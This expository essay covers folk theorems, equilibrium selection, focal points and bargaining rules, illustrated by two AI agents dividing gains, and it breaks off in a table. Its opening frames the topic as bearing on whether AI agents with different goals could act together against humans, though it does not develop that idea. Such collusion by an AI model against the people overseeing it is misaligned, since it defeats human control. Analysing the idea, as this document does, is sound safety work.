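# Folk theorems, many equilibria and disputes among AI agents over dividing gains

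## What folk theorems prove and what they leave undecided

In game theory, a folk theorem is a result about what behaviour self-interested agents can sustain when they meet repeatedly. Agents who would cheat each other if they met only once can cooperate in a long relationship, because each can punish the other's cheating at later meetings. It is called a folk theorem because game theorists passed the result around for years before anyone published it. Economists use such theorems to study cartels, dealings between firms and their suppliers, and informal insurance among neighbours. The same mathematics applies to software agents, so it bears on the AI safety question of whether AI agents with different goals could act together against humans.

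Folk theorems prove that patient agents can sustain cooperation with almost any division of the gains. The theorems do not determine which division the agents will reach.

### A game with 10 to divide

A repeated game consists of a stage game, which the same agents play in every period, and a rule for adding up payoffs over time. In the example used here, the sharing game, two agents, A and B, can produce 10 units per period by working together. In each period, they simultaneously choose either to contribute and claim a share of the 10, or to seize. If both contribute and their claims total 10 or less, each receives its claim and any remainder is wasted. If their claims total more than 10 (incompatible demands), each gets 2. If one seizes and the other contributes, the one that seizes gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both seize, each gets 2.

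| A's payoff, then B's | B contributes, claiming y | B seizes |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes, claiming x** | x, y if x + y ≤ 10; otherwise 2, 2 | 0, 10 |
| **A seizes** | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

After every period, each agent sees what the other did and can use this to decide whether to contribute or seize next. *Equilibrium in Supergames with the Overtaking Criterion* (Rubinstein 1979) describes a strategy for the whole game as a sequence of rules, each of which determines an agent's play in one period and may depend on what happened in earlier periods. An example is "Claim 5 until B seizes, then seize forever."

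The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to a payoff one period later, so 10 units next period are worth 10δ now and 10 units the period after are worth 10δ². Patient agents have δ near 1. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, separates two reasons to discount. Agents prefer to have things sooner, at a rate ρ, and the game may end after the current period, with probability ω. Together these give δ = (1 − ω)/(1 + ρ). With both at 5 per cent, δ is about 0.905. An agent with no impatience still discounts if the game might end. To put a long stream of payoffs on the same scale as a single payoff, theorists multiply the discounted sum by 1 − δ, so a stream of x in every period is worth x. All the averages below are calculated this way.

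A Nash equilibrium, here called an equilibrium, is a set of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by deviating alone. If A and B play the sharing game once, the only equilibrium is for both to seize. If the other agent seizes, seizing brings 2 and contributing brings 0. If the other agent contributes, seizing brings 10, and no claim can bring more. So each gets 2, when they could have had 5 each, or 7 and 3. In this respect the sharing game resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

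The minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold an agent that responds as well as it can. The punishers may randomise, and Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games*, shows why this matters with matching pennies, where one player wins by matching the other's coin and the other by mismatching. A punisher who must choose predictably cannot hold its opponent below 1, but one who flips the coin can hold it to 0. In the sharing game nobody needs to randomise. The worst B can do to A is seize, A's best reply is to seize back, and A gets 2. This is also the disagreement payoff, which an agent gets while the two have not agreed on a division. The surplus is what cooperation yields beyond the sum of the disagreement payoffs, here 10 − 4 = 6.

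A pair of average payoffs is feasible if some pattern of play produces it, and individually rational if it gives each agent at least its minmax payoff. No equilibrium can leave an agent below that level on average, since the agent could play its best reply in each period. For A and B, the pairs that meet both conditions form a triangle with corners at (2, 2), (8, 2) and (2, 8). The long edge, from (8, 2) to (2, 8), contains the efficient outcomes, those in which neither agent can gain unless the other loses. A and B rank the points on that edge in opposite orders. Repetition therefore turns the sharing game into a bargaining problem, a game with several efficient equilibria that the agents rank differently.

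### Grim trigger and the range of shares

In the oldest form of the folk theorem, for any feasible payoffs that give every agent more than its minmax payoff, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with exactly those average payoffs if the agents discount the future little enough. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a proof that takes a few lines. Everyone plays the actions that produce the chosen payoffs. If one agent deviates, the others hold it to its minmax payoff forever. The deviator gains for one period and loses in every later one, and when the discount factor δ is close enough to 1, the losses outweigh the gain.

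Nash equilibrium requires that no player want to deviate first, but not that the others want to carry out the threatened punishment after a deviation. Punishing forever may hurt them more than the deviation did. Theorists therefore prefer subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies form an equilibrium from every point that play could reach, including those after a deviation.

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used a credible punishment. Under a strategy called grim trigger, agents cooperate until someone deviates, then play an equilibrium of the stage game forever. The punishment is credible because no agent gains by deviating from that equilibrium on its own. The theorem covers any feasible payoffs that give every agent more than it gets in some stage-game equilibrium. Manea points out that when a stage-game equilibrium gives everyone the minmax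 payoff, the theorem covers every feasible payoff above the minmax level. This is the case in the prisoner's dilemma and in the sharing game, where mutual seizing gives 2 and 2.

The arithmetic for A and B is short. Suppose A is to have x in every period and B 10 − x, and that after any departure both seize forever. If A conforms, it averages x. Its best departure is to seize, for 10 now and 2 in every later period, which averages

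(1 − δ) × 10 + δ × 2 = 10 − 8δ.

(Claiming more than x while B claims 10 − x is a poor way to cheat, because the claims clash and A gets 2 now and 2 forever.) So A stays with the arrangement only if x is at least 10 − 8δ. B's share must also be at least 10 − 8δ, so x can be at most 8δ. Both conditions can hold only if 10 − 8δ ≤ 8δ, that is, if δ is at least 0.625.

| Discount factor δ | Smallest share for A | Largest share for A | Width of the range |
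|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.625 | none | none | – |
| 0.625 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 2.08 | 7.92 | 5.84 |

No other punishment would widen these ranges, because a deviator can always get 2 per period by seizing, and grim trigger already limits it to that amount.

Patience makes cooperation possible, and above the threshold, more patience widens the range of divisions the agents can sustain. At δ = 0.625 they can sustain only the equal split, so there is no choice of division to dispute. At δ = 0.99 the range covers 5.84 of the 6 units of surplus. More generally, Manea proves that if the agents can condition their play on a public random signal, every payoff combination they can sustain at a lower discount factor remains sustainable at a higher one.

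### When punishing hurts the punisher

Friedman's theorem does not cover payoffs above the minmax level but below what the stage-game equilibrium gives. To support those payoffs, agents need harsher threats, and carrying out a harsh threat may leave the punisher much worse off. Aumann and Shapley, and separately Rubinstein, had solved this problem for agents who do not discount future payoffs. In their solution, the other agents hold down the deviator's payoff just long enough to wipe out its gain from deviating. If an agent shirks the job of punishing, the rest punish that agent, and anyone who shirks that punishment is punished in turn.

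Fudenberg and Maskin show that discounting can undermine threats to punish those who fail to punish. In their example, the punisher loses 2 in every period in which it holds the other player's payoff to 0. It will accept that loss only if refusing would bring it a longer punishment, and whoever carries out that punishment must be threatened with one longer still. But an agent that discounts gives almost no weight to punishment far in the future, so making a punishment longer eventually adds almost nothing to the threat.

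Their remedy for two players is that, after any deviation, each minmaxes the other for a fixed number of periods, and then both return to the original path. If either deviates during the punishment, the count starts again. Neither can gain by doing so, because the other is already holding it to its minmax payoff and restarting the count delays the return to the original path.

With three or more players there may be no set of actions in which everyone minmaxes everyone at once. Here the construction uses rewards. In the form Manea gives it:

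1. The agents play the agreed actions. If agent i deviates, they go to step 2.
2. For T periods the others hold i to its minmax payoff. If agent j fails to do its part, j becomes the target and a new count of T begins.
3. After that they settle forever on payoffs that give i less than the original agreement did, and give each punisher a small bonus over what it would get had it been the last target.

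The punishment has to last enough periods, T, to cancel what a deviator can gain in one period. The discount factor δ then has to be high enough that the punishers' bonus, which comes later but continues forever, outweighs what they lose during the T periods of punishing.

The bonus requires a technical condition, because the agents must be able to reward the punishers without also rewarding the culprit. Fudenberg and Maskin guarantee this by assuming full dimensionality, which means that the set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players, so each player's payoff can vary separately. They also give a three-player game in which the condition fails because all three players always receive the same amount. Two of them could hold the third to 0 in a single round, yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game gives an average below 1/4. Manea reports that Abreu,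 Dutta and Smith later weakened the condition to require only that no two players have equivalent payoff functions. Agents with conflicting goals easily meet this requirement. It can fail when agents want the same thing, but then they have no shares to dispute. For two players, the theorem needs no such condition.

### What can last and what will happen

All of these theorems show that if A and B both expect a certain pattern of play, and δ is high enough, neither will want to deviate from it. They don't establish how A and B come to expect that pattern, or whether they will expect the same one. If A plays the 7–3 equilibrium and B plays the 3–7 one, each is following a strategy that belongs to an equilibrium, but in the first period both claim 7 of the 10 available.

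The theorems also don't guarantee that the agents will avoid waste. At δ = 0.9, A and B can seize from each other forever. They can also each claim 3 in every period and let 4 units go to waste, with any other claim setting off permanent seizing. Each then gets 3, which is more than the 2.8 it needs. *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* (Aumann and Sorin, 1989) gives a starker example, in which both players always receive the same payoff. They could get 2 each, but getting 1 each is still an equilibrium, however many times they repeat the game.

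Aumann and Sorin found a model in which cooperation necessarily follows. Each player thinks there is a small probability that the other is an automaton with a limited memory of the past. In a long enough game, every equilibrium in which neither player randomises then comes close to the best outcome. But the result holds only for games of common interest, where one outcome is best for everybody. Where there are several efficient outcomes, the players have, in their words, "a conflict of interest in agreeing on which efficient outcome to reach". In general the model then has no equilibrium without randomising, so it doesn't help with dividing 10 units.

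Rasmusen looked at observable behaviour instead of average payoffs and found even less restriction. Given the dimensionality condition and enough patience, any sequence of actions over any finite number of periods is the opening of some subgame-perfect equilibrium. For example, an equilibrium can begin with a hundred periods of mutual seizing and then settle into a 5–5 split. Some of these openings include periods in which an agent gets less than its minmax payoff. In the sharing game with δ = 0.9, B might let A seize in the first period and then accept 2.8 per period. B averages 2.52, which is still better than the 2 it would get by resisting, and A averages 7.48, more than it could get from any fixed share. Agents can also take turns letting each other seize, and this is sustainable with δ as low as 0.25, because an agent that refuses its turn as victim gets only 2 that period, while an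 agent that cheats on a fixed split gets 10. The threshold of 0.625 and the ranges in the table thus apply to fixed shares with both agents contributing, and other patterns add further equilibria.

Because folk theorems exclude so little, Rasmusen holds that anyone who favours one equilibrium must show that it exists and also argue why it should prevail over the many others. Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, notes that analysts sometimes implicitly assume that players coordinate on a cooperative equilibrium whenever there is one. Friedman himself had wanted something more specific than a large set of equilibria. His paper, which a collection on oligopoly reprinted as *A non-cooperative equilibrium for supergames* (1989), opens by proposing one particular solution, based on the players' "temptation" to deviate and similar in some ways to the cooperative solution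 that John Nash had proposed for bargaining. The grim-trigger theorem for which Fudenberg and Maskin cite Friedman does not depend on that proposal. Equilibrium selection, meaning whatever leads agents to one equilibrium among several, has to come from outside the theorem, for instance from a focal point, an outcome that each agent expects the others to pick because it stands out.

*The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) shows that an infinite horizon is neither necessary nor sufficient for a folk theorem. A known last period can rule out cooperation. If A and B know which period is last, both will seize in it. Nothing they do in the period before can then affect what follows, so both seize there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first period. Without cooperation, there is no dispute over shares. But cooperation can also fail in a game that never ends.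 The paper's example is an endless prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor that declines towards one half, following δ = 1/2 + γᵗ/2 in period t. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a player who cooperates alone gets −3. If defecting against a cooperator gives 5, the only equilibrium payoff is 0 each, however close γ is to 1. If it gives 4, the equilibrium payoffs include the whole individually rational set for γ close enough to 1. According to the paper, a folk theorem depends on whether the final stretch of the game allows a severe enough threat, which requires that stretch to have more than one equilibrium of its own.

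A slight doubt about the other player's rationality can supply such a threat in a finite game. Models of this sort often seem to have far fewer equilibria than the infinite ones. Fudenberg and Maskin trace that to the modeller's choice of which irrationality to allow. By varying the kind while keeping its probability as small as they like, they recover the entire range of infinite-horizon payoffs. (A parallel folk theorem covers programs that can read each other's code, and it reaches a similar range without any repetition.)

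The theorems so far assume that agents see each other's past actions, and weaker visibility can limit cooperation. In an example of Wolitzky's, two partners see only a shared signal, good or bad, which is good with probability p if both work and q if one shirks. Joint effort is worth 2 to each. In equilibria where both always act alike, neither can get more than 2 − (1 − p)/(p − q), however patient they are. For p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, this limit is about 1.67. The partners fall short of 2 because they must punish some bad signals to deter shirking, and bad signals sometimes occur even when both work. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) requires the same strategies to remain optimal at every sufficiently high discount factor. A folk theorem still holds under this requirement if actions are visible. If each player instead sees only a private signal, independent of the other's, the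 players defect in every round in games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

### Would the agents carry out the punishment?

Subgame perfection does not ensure that players would carry out grim trigger's punishment. Suppose A and B have been splitting 5–5 and A seizes once. The strategies then prescribe mutual seizing forever, at 2 each. Neither agent gains by abandoning the punishment alone, but both would gain by abandoning it together, and they may be able to talk. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubt that players who believe cooperation is sustainable would give it up for good because one of them once cheated. If A can foresee the reconciliation, the threat will not deter A from seizing.

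An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of the continuations it prescribes after different histories is worse for both players than another. Grim trigger fails this test because "seize forever" is worse for both players than "carry on splitting".

This requirement does not narrow the possible divisions in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to a reviewer of *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, the paper shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible, individually rational outcome with punishments from which the punisher profits. The reviewer says this proved Farrell "spectacularly wrong", as he had conjectured in 1983 that the requirement would eliminate everything except constant defection.

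The device carries over to the sharing game. After A seizes, it must do penance by contributing for a while and letting B seize. B collects 10 per period, so it has no reason to end the penance early. With an equal split and δ = 0.9, two periods of penance are enough to deter cheating. If A cheats, it gets 10 once, then 0 twice, then 5 again, a discounted average of about 4.65, compared with 5 from keeping to the split. If A refuses the penance and seizes back, it gets 2 and the two periods start over, so it averages about 3.85 instead of the 4.05 it would get by serving them. The agents' payoffs add up to the full 10 in every period of this plan, so abandoning it could never benefit both of them.

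Farrell and Maskin give the general condition. When players are patient enough, a pair of payoffs meets the requirement if, for each player, some pair of actions keeps that player below its share even when it plays its best reply, while giving the other player at least its own share. In the sharing game, "you contribute, I seize" does this for every division in which both players get more than 2. The requirement rules out grim trigger but none of these divisions.

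In other games, renegotiation does reduce the set of payoffs that players can sustain. Farrell and Maskin give the example of a duopoly in which two firms choose quantities. Without renegotiation, the firms could sustain any split of the joint profit. With it, each firm must get more than 1/9 of that profit, or more than 1/4 if every punishment must also be efficient. When the firms compete on price, each needs about 0.318 of the profit. These conditions rule out the most unequal splits but allow a wide range of others, and they don't favor the equal split within that range. The reduction is greatest in a variant of stone-paper-scissors, where players can sustain only the payoffs of the stage-game equilibrium.

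Even the premise that players will always negotiate their way out of mutual harm is open to challenge. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* treats proposals as moves in the game. A player may then reject an offer that would make both players better off, because the equilibrium rewards the refusal with an even better outcome.

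## Focal points and other ways one equilibrium gets selected

A and B can sustain a range of splits of their 10 units, and neither patience nor credible punishment determines which one they play. Yet agents sometimes choose the same equilibrium without bargaining. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the best-known explanation in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

### Schelling's focal points

Schelling asked his students how they would meet someone in New York City if they couldn't arrange a time or place beforehand. According to the American Economic Association, many said they would go to the clock in Grand Central Station at noon. Any other place would work just as well if both people went there. Grand Central works because it stands out, and because each person can expect the other to see that it does.

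*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example. Two agents each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they choose the same one. Random choices would match about once in a hundred tries, but people often pick 1, 50 or 100. If A thinks B is even slightly more likely to choose 50 than any other number, A's best choice is 50. B can work this out, which gives B another reason to choose 50, so a slight tendency can grow into a firm expectation.

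Schelling thought the same process could settle conflicts. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, recount his example of two army commanders who cannot talk but want to stop their advance without a battle. Both may see a river as the obvious place to stop. Even if this leaves one commander with worse land, he does best to accept it, because the other commander expects the river to be the boundary and will fight for anything beyond it. Similarly, if A and B both expected a 7–3 split for some arbitrary reason, B would get 3 by going along with it and 2 by claiming more.

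He extended the argument to bargainers who can talk but face a deadline. Just before the deadline, each must make a last move with no time for a reply. If both know which agreement would stand out at that point, they can expect it from the start.

Some cues lie in the payoffs themselves. An equal split or the largest total can stand out to any agent that knows the game. Other cues, such as names, precedents and landmarks, need a shared background. An agent that likes round decimal numbers might choose 50, and one that likes round binary numbers might choose 64. Even people who all understand the game can respond to cues differently. Jackson and Xing (2014), in *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, ran online games with over 1,000 people, mostly from India and the United States. Players could coordinate on either of two very unequal outcomes or on an equal one with a slightly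 lower total. Isoni and colleagues report that Indian participants were more likely than Americans to follow a label that pointed to an unequal outcome, while Americans responded more when the label pointed to the equal one. (Language models have gaps of their own here: Aharon and colleagues found that they often match people at such games but fail when the obvious answer depends on culture.)

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

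In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten ignored labels and compared equilibria only by their payoffs. The stag hunt shows how their two main criteria can conflict. Two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both to catch, and a hare, which either can catch alone.

| First hunter's payoff, then second's | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
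| **First hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every agent gets more in it, so stag payoff-dominates hare. But hunting stag is risky because its payoff depends on what the other hunter does. If the other hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag brings 4p on average and hunting hare brings 3 for certain, so stag is better only when p exceeds 3/4. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so sets p at one half, should hunt hare.

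Risk dominance captures this by multiplying what each of the two agents would lose by switching alone from an equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product risk-dominates the other. A hunter who switches alone loses 1 from the stag equilibrium and 3 from the hare equilibrium. The products are 1 and 9, so the hare equilibrium risk-dominates. When risk dominance and payoff dominance favor different equilibria, as they do here, Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, which assumes a good deal of trust between the hunters.

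Payoff dominance cannot help A and B divide 10 units, since any efficient split that is better for one is worse for the other. Risk dominance can, by selecting the split with the larger product of what each agent would lose by deviating alone. Suppose the choice is between 5–5 and 7–3, so that A claims 5 or 7 and B claims 5 or 3, and each gets a fallback of 2 if the claims clash. At 5–5, A would lose 3 by switching to 7, which clashes with B's 5, and B would lose 2 by switching to 3, for a product of 6. At 7–3, A would lose 2 and B would lose 1, for a product of 2. Risk dominance therefore selects the even split over 7–3, and it does the same against every other efficient split, because A and B have the same fallback and the same technology for producing the 10 units.

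Risk dominance also bears on whether agents start cooperating in a repeated game. Let A and B each choose between seizing in every period and grim trigger with a 5–5 split. Against a grim-trigger partner, grim trigger averages 5 and constant seizing averages 10 − 8δ. Against a constant seizer, grim trigger averages 2δ and constant seizing averages 2. An agent that thinks both kinds of partner equally likely should cooperate if 5 + 2δ exceeds 12 − 8δ, that is, if δ exceeds 0.7. When δ is between 0.625 and 0.7, cooperation is an equilibrium, but constant seizing is risk-dominant.

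In 2011 Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette published an experiment on whether people cooperate when cooperation is an equilibrium. University students played many repeated prisoner's dilemmas against changing partners, and after each round the game continued with probability one half or three quarters. As the students gained experience, cooperation became rare where it was not an equilibrium and stayed low where it was an equilibrium but not a risk-dominant one. Even risk dominance did not guarantee cooperation, which reached high rates only when conditions were well above the threshold for risk dominance. The existence of a cooperative equilibrium is therefore a poor predictor of cooperation, at least among students.

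For patient agents, though, this test rules out very few shares. At δ = 0.9, requiring cooperation to risk-dominate permanent seizing shrinks the range of fixed shares for A only from 2.8–7.2 to about 2.81–7.19.

### Conventions that survive mistakes

An agent in a large population may not need to reason about salience or risk, because it can look at what others have been doing. In 1993 the economist Peyton Young published a model of bargaining that works this way. Members of two populations, such as landlords and tenants, meet in pairs over many periods. Both members of a pair make demands at the same time. If the demands are compatible, each gets what it asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Before making a demand, each looks at a random sample of recent demands by the other population and picks the best reply to that sample. Occasionally, someone errs and demands something else.

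Without errors, the populations can settle into any split and stay there, because everyone's sample then shows the same demands. Errors make some splits easier to leave than others. Suppose the convention is 7 for landlords and 3 for tenants, with demands in whole units, and a few tenants mistakenly demand 4. If these make up a fraction f of a landlord's sample, demanding 7 brings 7(1 − f) on average and retreating to 6 brings 6, so the landlord retreats once f exceeds 1/7. If landlords instead start demanding 8 by mistake, a tenant compares 3(1 − f) with 2 and retreats only when f exceeds 1/3. Mistakes therefore move the convention from 7–3 to 6–4 much more easily than to 8–2. At 6–4, landlords retreat once f exceeds 1/6. At 5–5, neither side retreats until mistaken demands for 6 make up a fifth of its sample, so the even split takes more mistakes to change than any of its neighbours.

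If errors are rare enough, then over a long enough history the populations spend nearly all their time at the convention that is hardest to dislodge. Young proved that this convention is approximately the split given by John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining. If the two populations have identical characteristics, it is the equal split.

The result depends on the assumptions. Suppose landlords look at 20 past demands and tenants at only 10. At 5–5, moving a landlord then takes more than four mistaken demands, while moving a tenant takes just over two. The convention therefore drifts in the landlords' favour until both sides are equally hard to move, at about 6.7 to 3.3, so the better-informed side ends up with more. The source of the errors can also affect the result. In contract games, where the two sides get something only if they name the same division, random errors and deliberate attempts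 to get better terms can favour different divisions.

The larger difficulty is time, because several agents rarely err together. If each agent independently errs once in a hundred demands, the probability that four given agents all err at once is one in 100 million. Two agents that meet for the first time have no population or history to draw a convention from, unless they take one from somebody else's records.

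Over shorter periods, the starting point can matter more than the payoffs. *Master Class on Structural Nonequilibrium Models of Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, 2009) describes an experiment by Van Huyck, Cook and Battalio in which groups of seven people repeatedly chose effort levels from 1 to 14. Each person's payoff depended on their own choice and the group's median, which the experimenters announced after each round. Five of the ten groups happened to start with a median of 8 or more and converged almost perfectly on everyone choosing 12, which paid each person 112. The other five started at 7 or below and ended up at 3, which paid 60. Everyone in those groups would have preferred the other equilibrium, but no one could move the group there alone.

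### When ten cents is enough to break a focal point

In Schelling's New York problem, both people are equally happy with every meeting place. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested what happens when they are not. Two players each chose X or Y without communicating and earned money only if they chose alike. Isoni and colleagues report that when a match paid both players $5, 76 per cent chose X, so two players drawn at random would match 64 per cent of the time.

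Then the experimenters made X slightly better for one player and Y slightly better for the other, by paying the favoured player $5.10 instead of $5. The share choosing X fell to 52 per cent and the expected matching rate to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent that players would have achieved by tossing coins. When the favoured player got $6 or $10, the matching rate was 46 or 47 per cent.

The mistakes differed with the size of the gap. At ten cents, players who stood to gain from X chose it less often than their partners did. At a dollar or more, most players on both sides chose the option that paid them more. Crawford and colleagues suggest that players use level-k reasoning, in which a player guesses the other's instinctive choice and reasons a step or two from there, and team reasoning, in which a player asks what would be best for the pair. Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake size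 and the power of focal points in coordination games*, found that higher stakes made people more likely to follow the label when payoffs were symmetric but made no difference when they were not.

X and Y are weak labels for a bargaining problem, and an experiment that Isoni ran with other colleagues in 2013 gave Schelling's idea more support. Two players had bases on opposite sides of an on-screen grid containing two valuable discs, and each privately claimed discs. If both claimed the same disc, both got nothing. In some games, one disc lay near each player's base, suggesting an obvious division, while in others the positions gave no such hint. The table shows players' expected earnings as a percentage of the money available.

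| Values of the two discs | One disc near each player | No hint from position | Gain from the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4 | 46.7 | 37.7 |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8 | 48.6 | 16.2 |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4 | 45.7 | 5.7 |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9 | 35.0 | 1.9 |

The hint still helps when the discs are worth 6 and 5, so a ten-cent difference does not always make it useless. But it helps steadily less as the gap between the payoffs widens, and at 10 and 1 its effect is no longer significant. A later experiment separated conflict from inequality by using games in which the same player got more in every equilibrium. Players agreed more often in these games than in games where they preferred different equilibria, even with payoffs as unequal as 17 and 4.

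When players could watch each other's claims and change their own for 90 seconds, they first made sure that no money went unclaimed, then kept the split as even as they could. Position mattered only for deciding who got the larger share when the discs did not divide evenly, which is a smaller role than Schelling expected labels to have among bargainers who communicate.

Cues about the players themselves seem to have a stronger effect. Isoni and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment by Cooper and others that used a game with two equilibria, each giving a different player 600 points and the other 200. The players reached the equilibrium that favoured the first player 19 per cent of the time. When that player could also opt out for 100 points each, less than either player would get in either equilibrium, the rate rose to 63 per cent. Letting the first player send a non-binding message raised it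 to 96 per cent. A one-way message is very easy to set up, though the two agents must first agree on who gets to send it.

### Two equal splits in the same bargain

Players can use payoff-based cues without sharing a culture, but a game can have more than one such cue. In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) had pairs of people bargain by computer over how to divide lottery tickets. A player with 70 per cent of the tickets had a 70 per cent chance of winning a prize. The prize was $20 for one player and $5 for the other, and both got nothing if they did not agree before time ran out.

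The players can equalise either their chances of winning or their average earnings. If each gets half the tickets, the $20 player earns $10 on average and the $5 player $2.50. If the $20 player gets 20 per cent of the tickets and the $5 player 80 per cent, each earns $4 on average. Under standard bargaining theory at the time, the players should each get half the tickets whatever the prizes were, and knowing each other's prizes should make no difference.

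The experimenters varied who knew both prizes, and whether this was common knowledge, meaning that each player knew what the other had been told, knew that the other knew this, and so on. The lecture slides *Nash Bargaining* give the percentage of pairs that failed to agree:

| Who knew both prizes | Common knowledge | Not common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14 | 8 |
| Only the $20 player | 20 | 17 |
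| Only the $5 player | 19 | 33 |
| Both players | 17 | 26 |

Agreements clustered around 50–50 unless the $5 player knew both prizes, in which case a second cluster appeared at 20–80. In the worst case, a third of the pairs got nothing, even though any division that gave both players tickets would have given each a chance of a prize. Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, explains why pairs failed to agree. The $5 player knows about the $20 prize and asks for more tickets to compensate for having the smaller prize. The $20 player has only the other's word that the second prize is so small, and doubts it. The $5 player cannot tell whether the doubt is honest or a ploy. Without common knowledge, the $5 players who knew both prizes got better terms when they agreed, but they failed to agree so much more often that their average payoff did not change.

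Bargainers treated only some measures of equality as rivals to 50–50. In an earlier experiment, Roth, Malouf and Murnighan expressed the prizes in chips and told players how many chips the other player could win, but not what the other player's chips were worth. The players could have made the same arguments about chips that others had made about money, but they split the tickets about equally. Roth concludes that a social factor plays a part, a shared sense of which bargaining positions are credible.

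Experience can create that sense. In *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, Roth and Schoumaker (1982) had people play 25 bargaining games in which one player could win $40 and the other $10. Two of the three groups unknowingly played the first 15 games against a computer, which trained one group to expect 20–80 splits and the other to expect 50–50. In the last ten games, members of each group played each other and could see how their opponents had recently behaved. When they agreed, the $40 players got an average of 27.3 per cent of the tickets in the group trained on 20–80, 49.7 per cent in the group trained on 50–50 and 43.2 per cent in the untrained group. These differences did not fade over the ten games. Each trained group had 9 disagreements in 50 games and the untrained group had 15, although that gap could be chance. Binmore and colleagues (1993), in *Focal points and bargaining*,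 likewise trained people to use four different bargaining solutions, and Isoni and colleagues cite both experiments as evidence that an induced equilibrium can persist. What people learned beforehand can therefore decide which of several stable conventions they follow in the same game.

### How far the even split goes

People like even splits. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division of a sum and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Isoni and colleagues report that offers often average 40 to 50 per cent, that the most common offer is often exactly half, and that people often reject offers below 20 per cent. They add that this may come from a dislike of inequality, guilt or a social norm as well as from salience. Agents without those motives would lack some of the reasons people have for splitting evenly, so A and B might not settle on 5 each.

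They would still have the reasons that come from coordination, and in a symmetric game these all support the even split, which stands out, risk-dominates the alternatives, and is the convention that Young's process favours. If the gains come in lumps, the agents can take turns. For example, if the only workable splits are 7–3 and 3–7, alternating between them at δ = 0.9 gives an average of about 5.1 to the agent that gets the larger share first and 4.9 to the other. Tossing a fair coin that both can see removes even this advantage in expectation, and Benoît and Krishna note that such a device also makes cheating visible, because everyone knows what each agent should have done after each toss. A single toss could settle a permanent 7–3 split but not a permanent 8–2 split, because at δ = 0.9 the loser needs at least 2.8 per period to have a reason to keep contributing.

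Small differences between the agents weaken the case for an equal split. In a 1992 experiment by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, which Isoni and colleagues also review, two players who together held four aces could divide £10. When each had two aces, 95 per cent of players demanded £5. When one had three aces and the other had one, only about half of the players in each position did. A third of those with one ace asked for £2.50, while 24 per cent of those with three asked for £6. If one player asked for £6 and the other for £5, both got nothing. The aces were dealt at random, and players who had earned them through effort would presumably have had a stronger claim to a larger share.

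The same problem arises in the sharing game if B can get 4 per period without an agreement while A still gets 2. Each agent can then propose a split that is equal in some sense. A can propose 5–5, which gives both the same amount, and B can propose 4–6, which gives both 2 more than they would get without an agreement. If each agent claims its share under its own proposal, the claims add up to 11, but only 10 is available.

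## Rival rules for a fair split

A bargaining rule picks one division in a dispute such as the one between 5–5 and 4–6. Agents that follow the same rule and agree on the facts will make compatible claims. Economists have proposed many such rules. The three best known that take account of disagreement payoffs are the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules, which all pick 4–6, the split that favours B. The utilitarian rule, which maximises the total, does not single out a split here because every efficient split adds up to 10.

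The three rules give the same split because each unit adds the same amount to either agent's payoff, however many units that agent already has. Their results diverge when the agents value the resource differently.

### Four rules and one resource

Utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. An agent's gain from a division is its utility minus its disagreement payoff. Its best possible gain is the most it could gain from a division that leaves the other agent no worse off than disagreement would.

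| Rule | The efficient division it picks |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | maximises A's utility + B's utility |
| Nash | maximises A's gain × B's gain |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | makes A's gain ÷ A's best possible gain equal to B's gain ÷ B's best possible gain |
| Egalitarian | maximises the smaller of the two gains, which usually makes them equal |

Suppose A and B divide one resource and get nothing if they fail to agree. If A's share is s, its utility is 10√s, and B's is 20(1 − s). B values every part of the resource equally. A has diminishing returns, and the first quarter gives it half of its maximum utility.

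The utilitarian rule gives A more only while a little extra is worth more to A than to B. The extra is worth 5/√s per unit to A and 20 per unit to B, and the two values are equal at s = 1/16. The Nash rule maximises √s(1 − s), which peaks at s = 1/3. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each agent the same fraction of its maximum utility, which is 10 for A and 20 for B, so √s = 1 − s. The egalitarian rule gives both agents equal utility, so 10√s = 20(1 − s).

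| Rule | A's share | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 6% | 2.5 | 18.75 |
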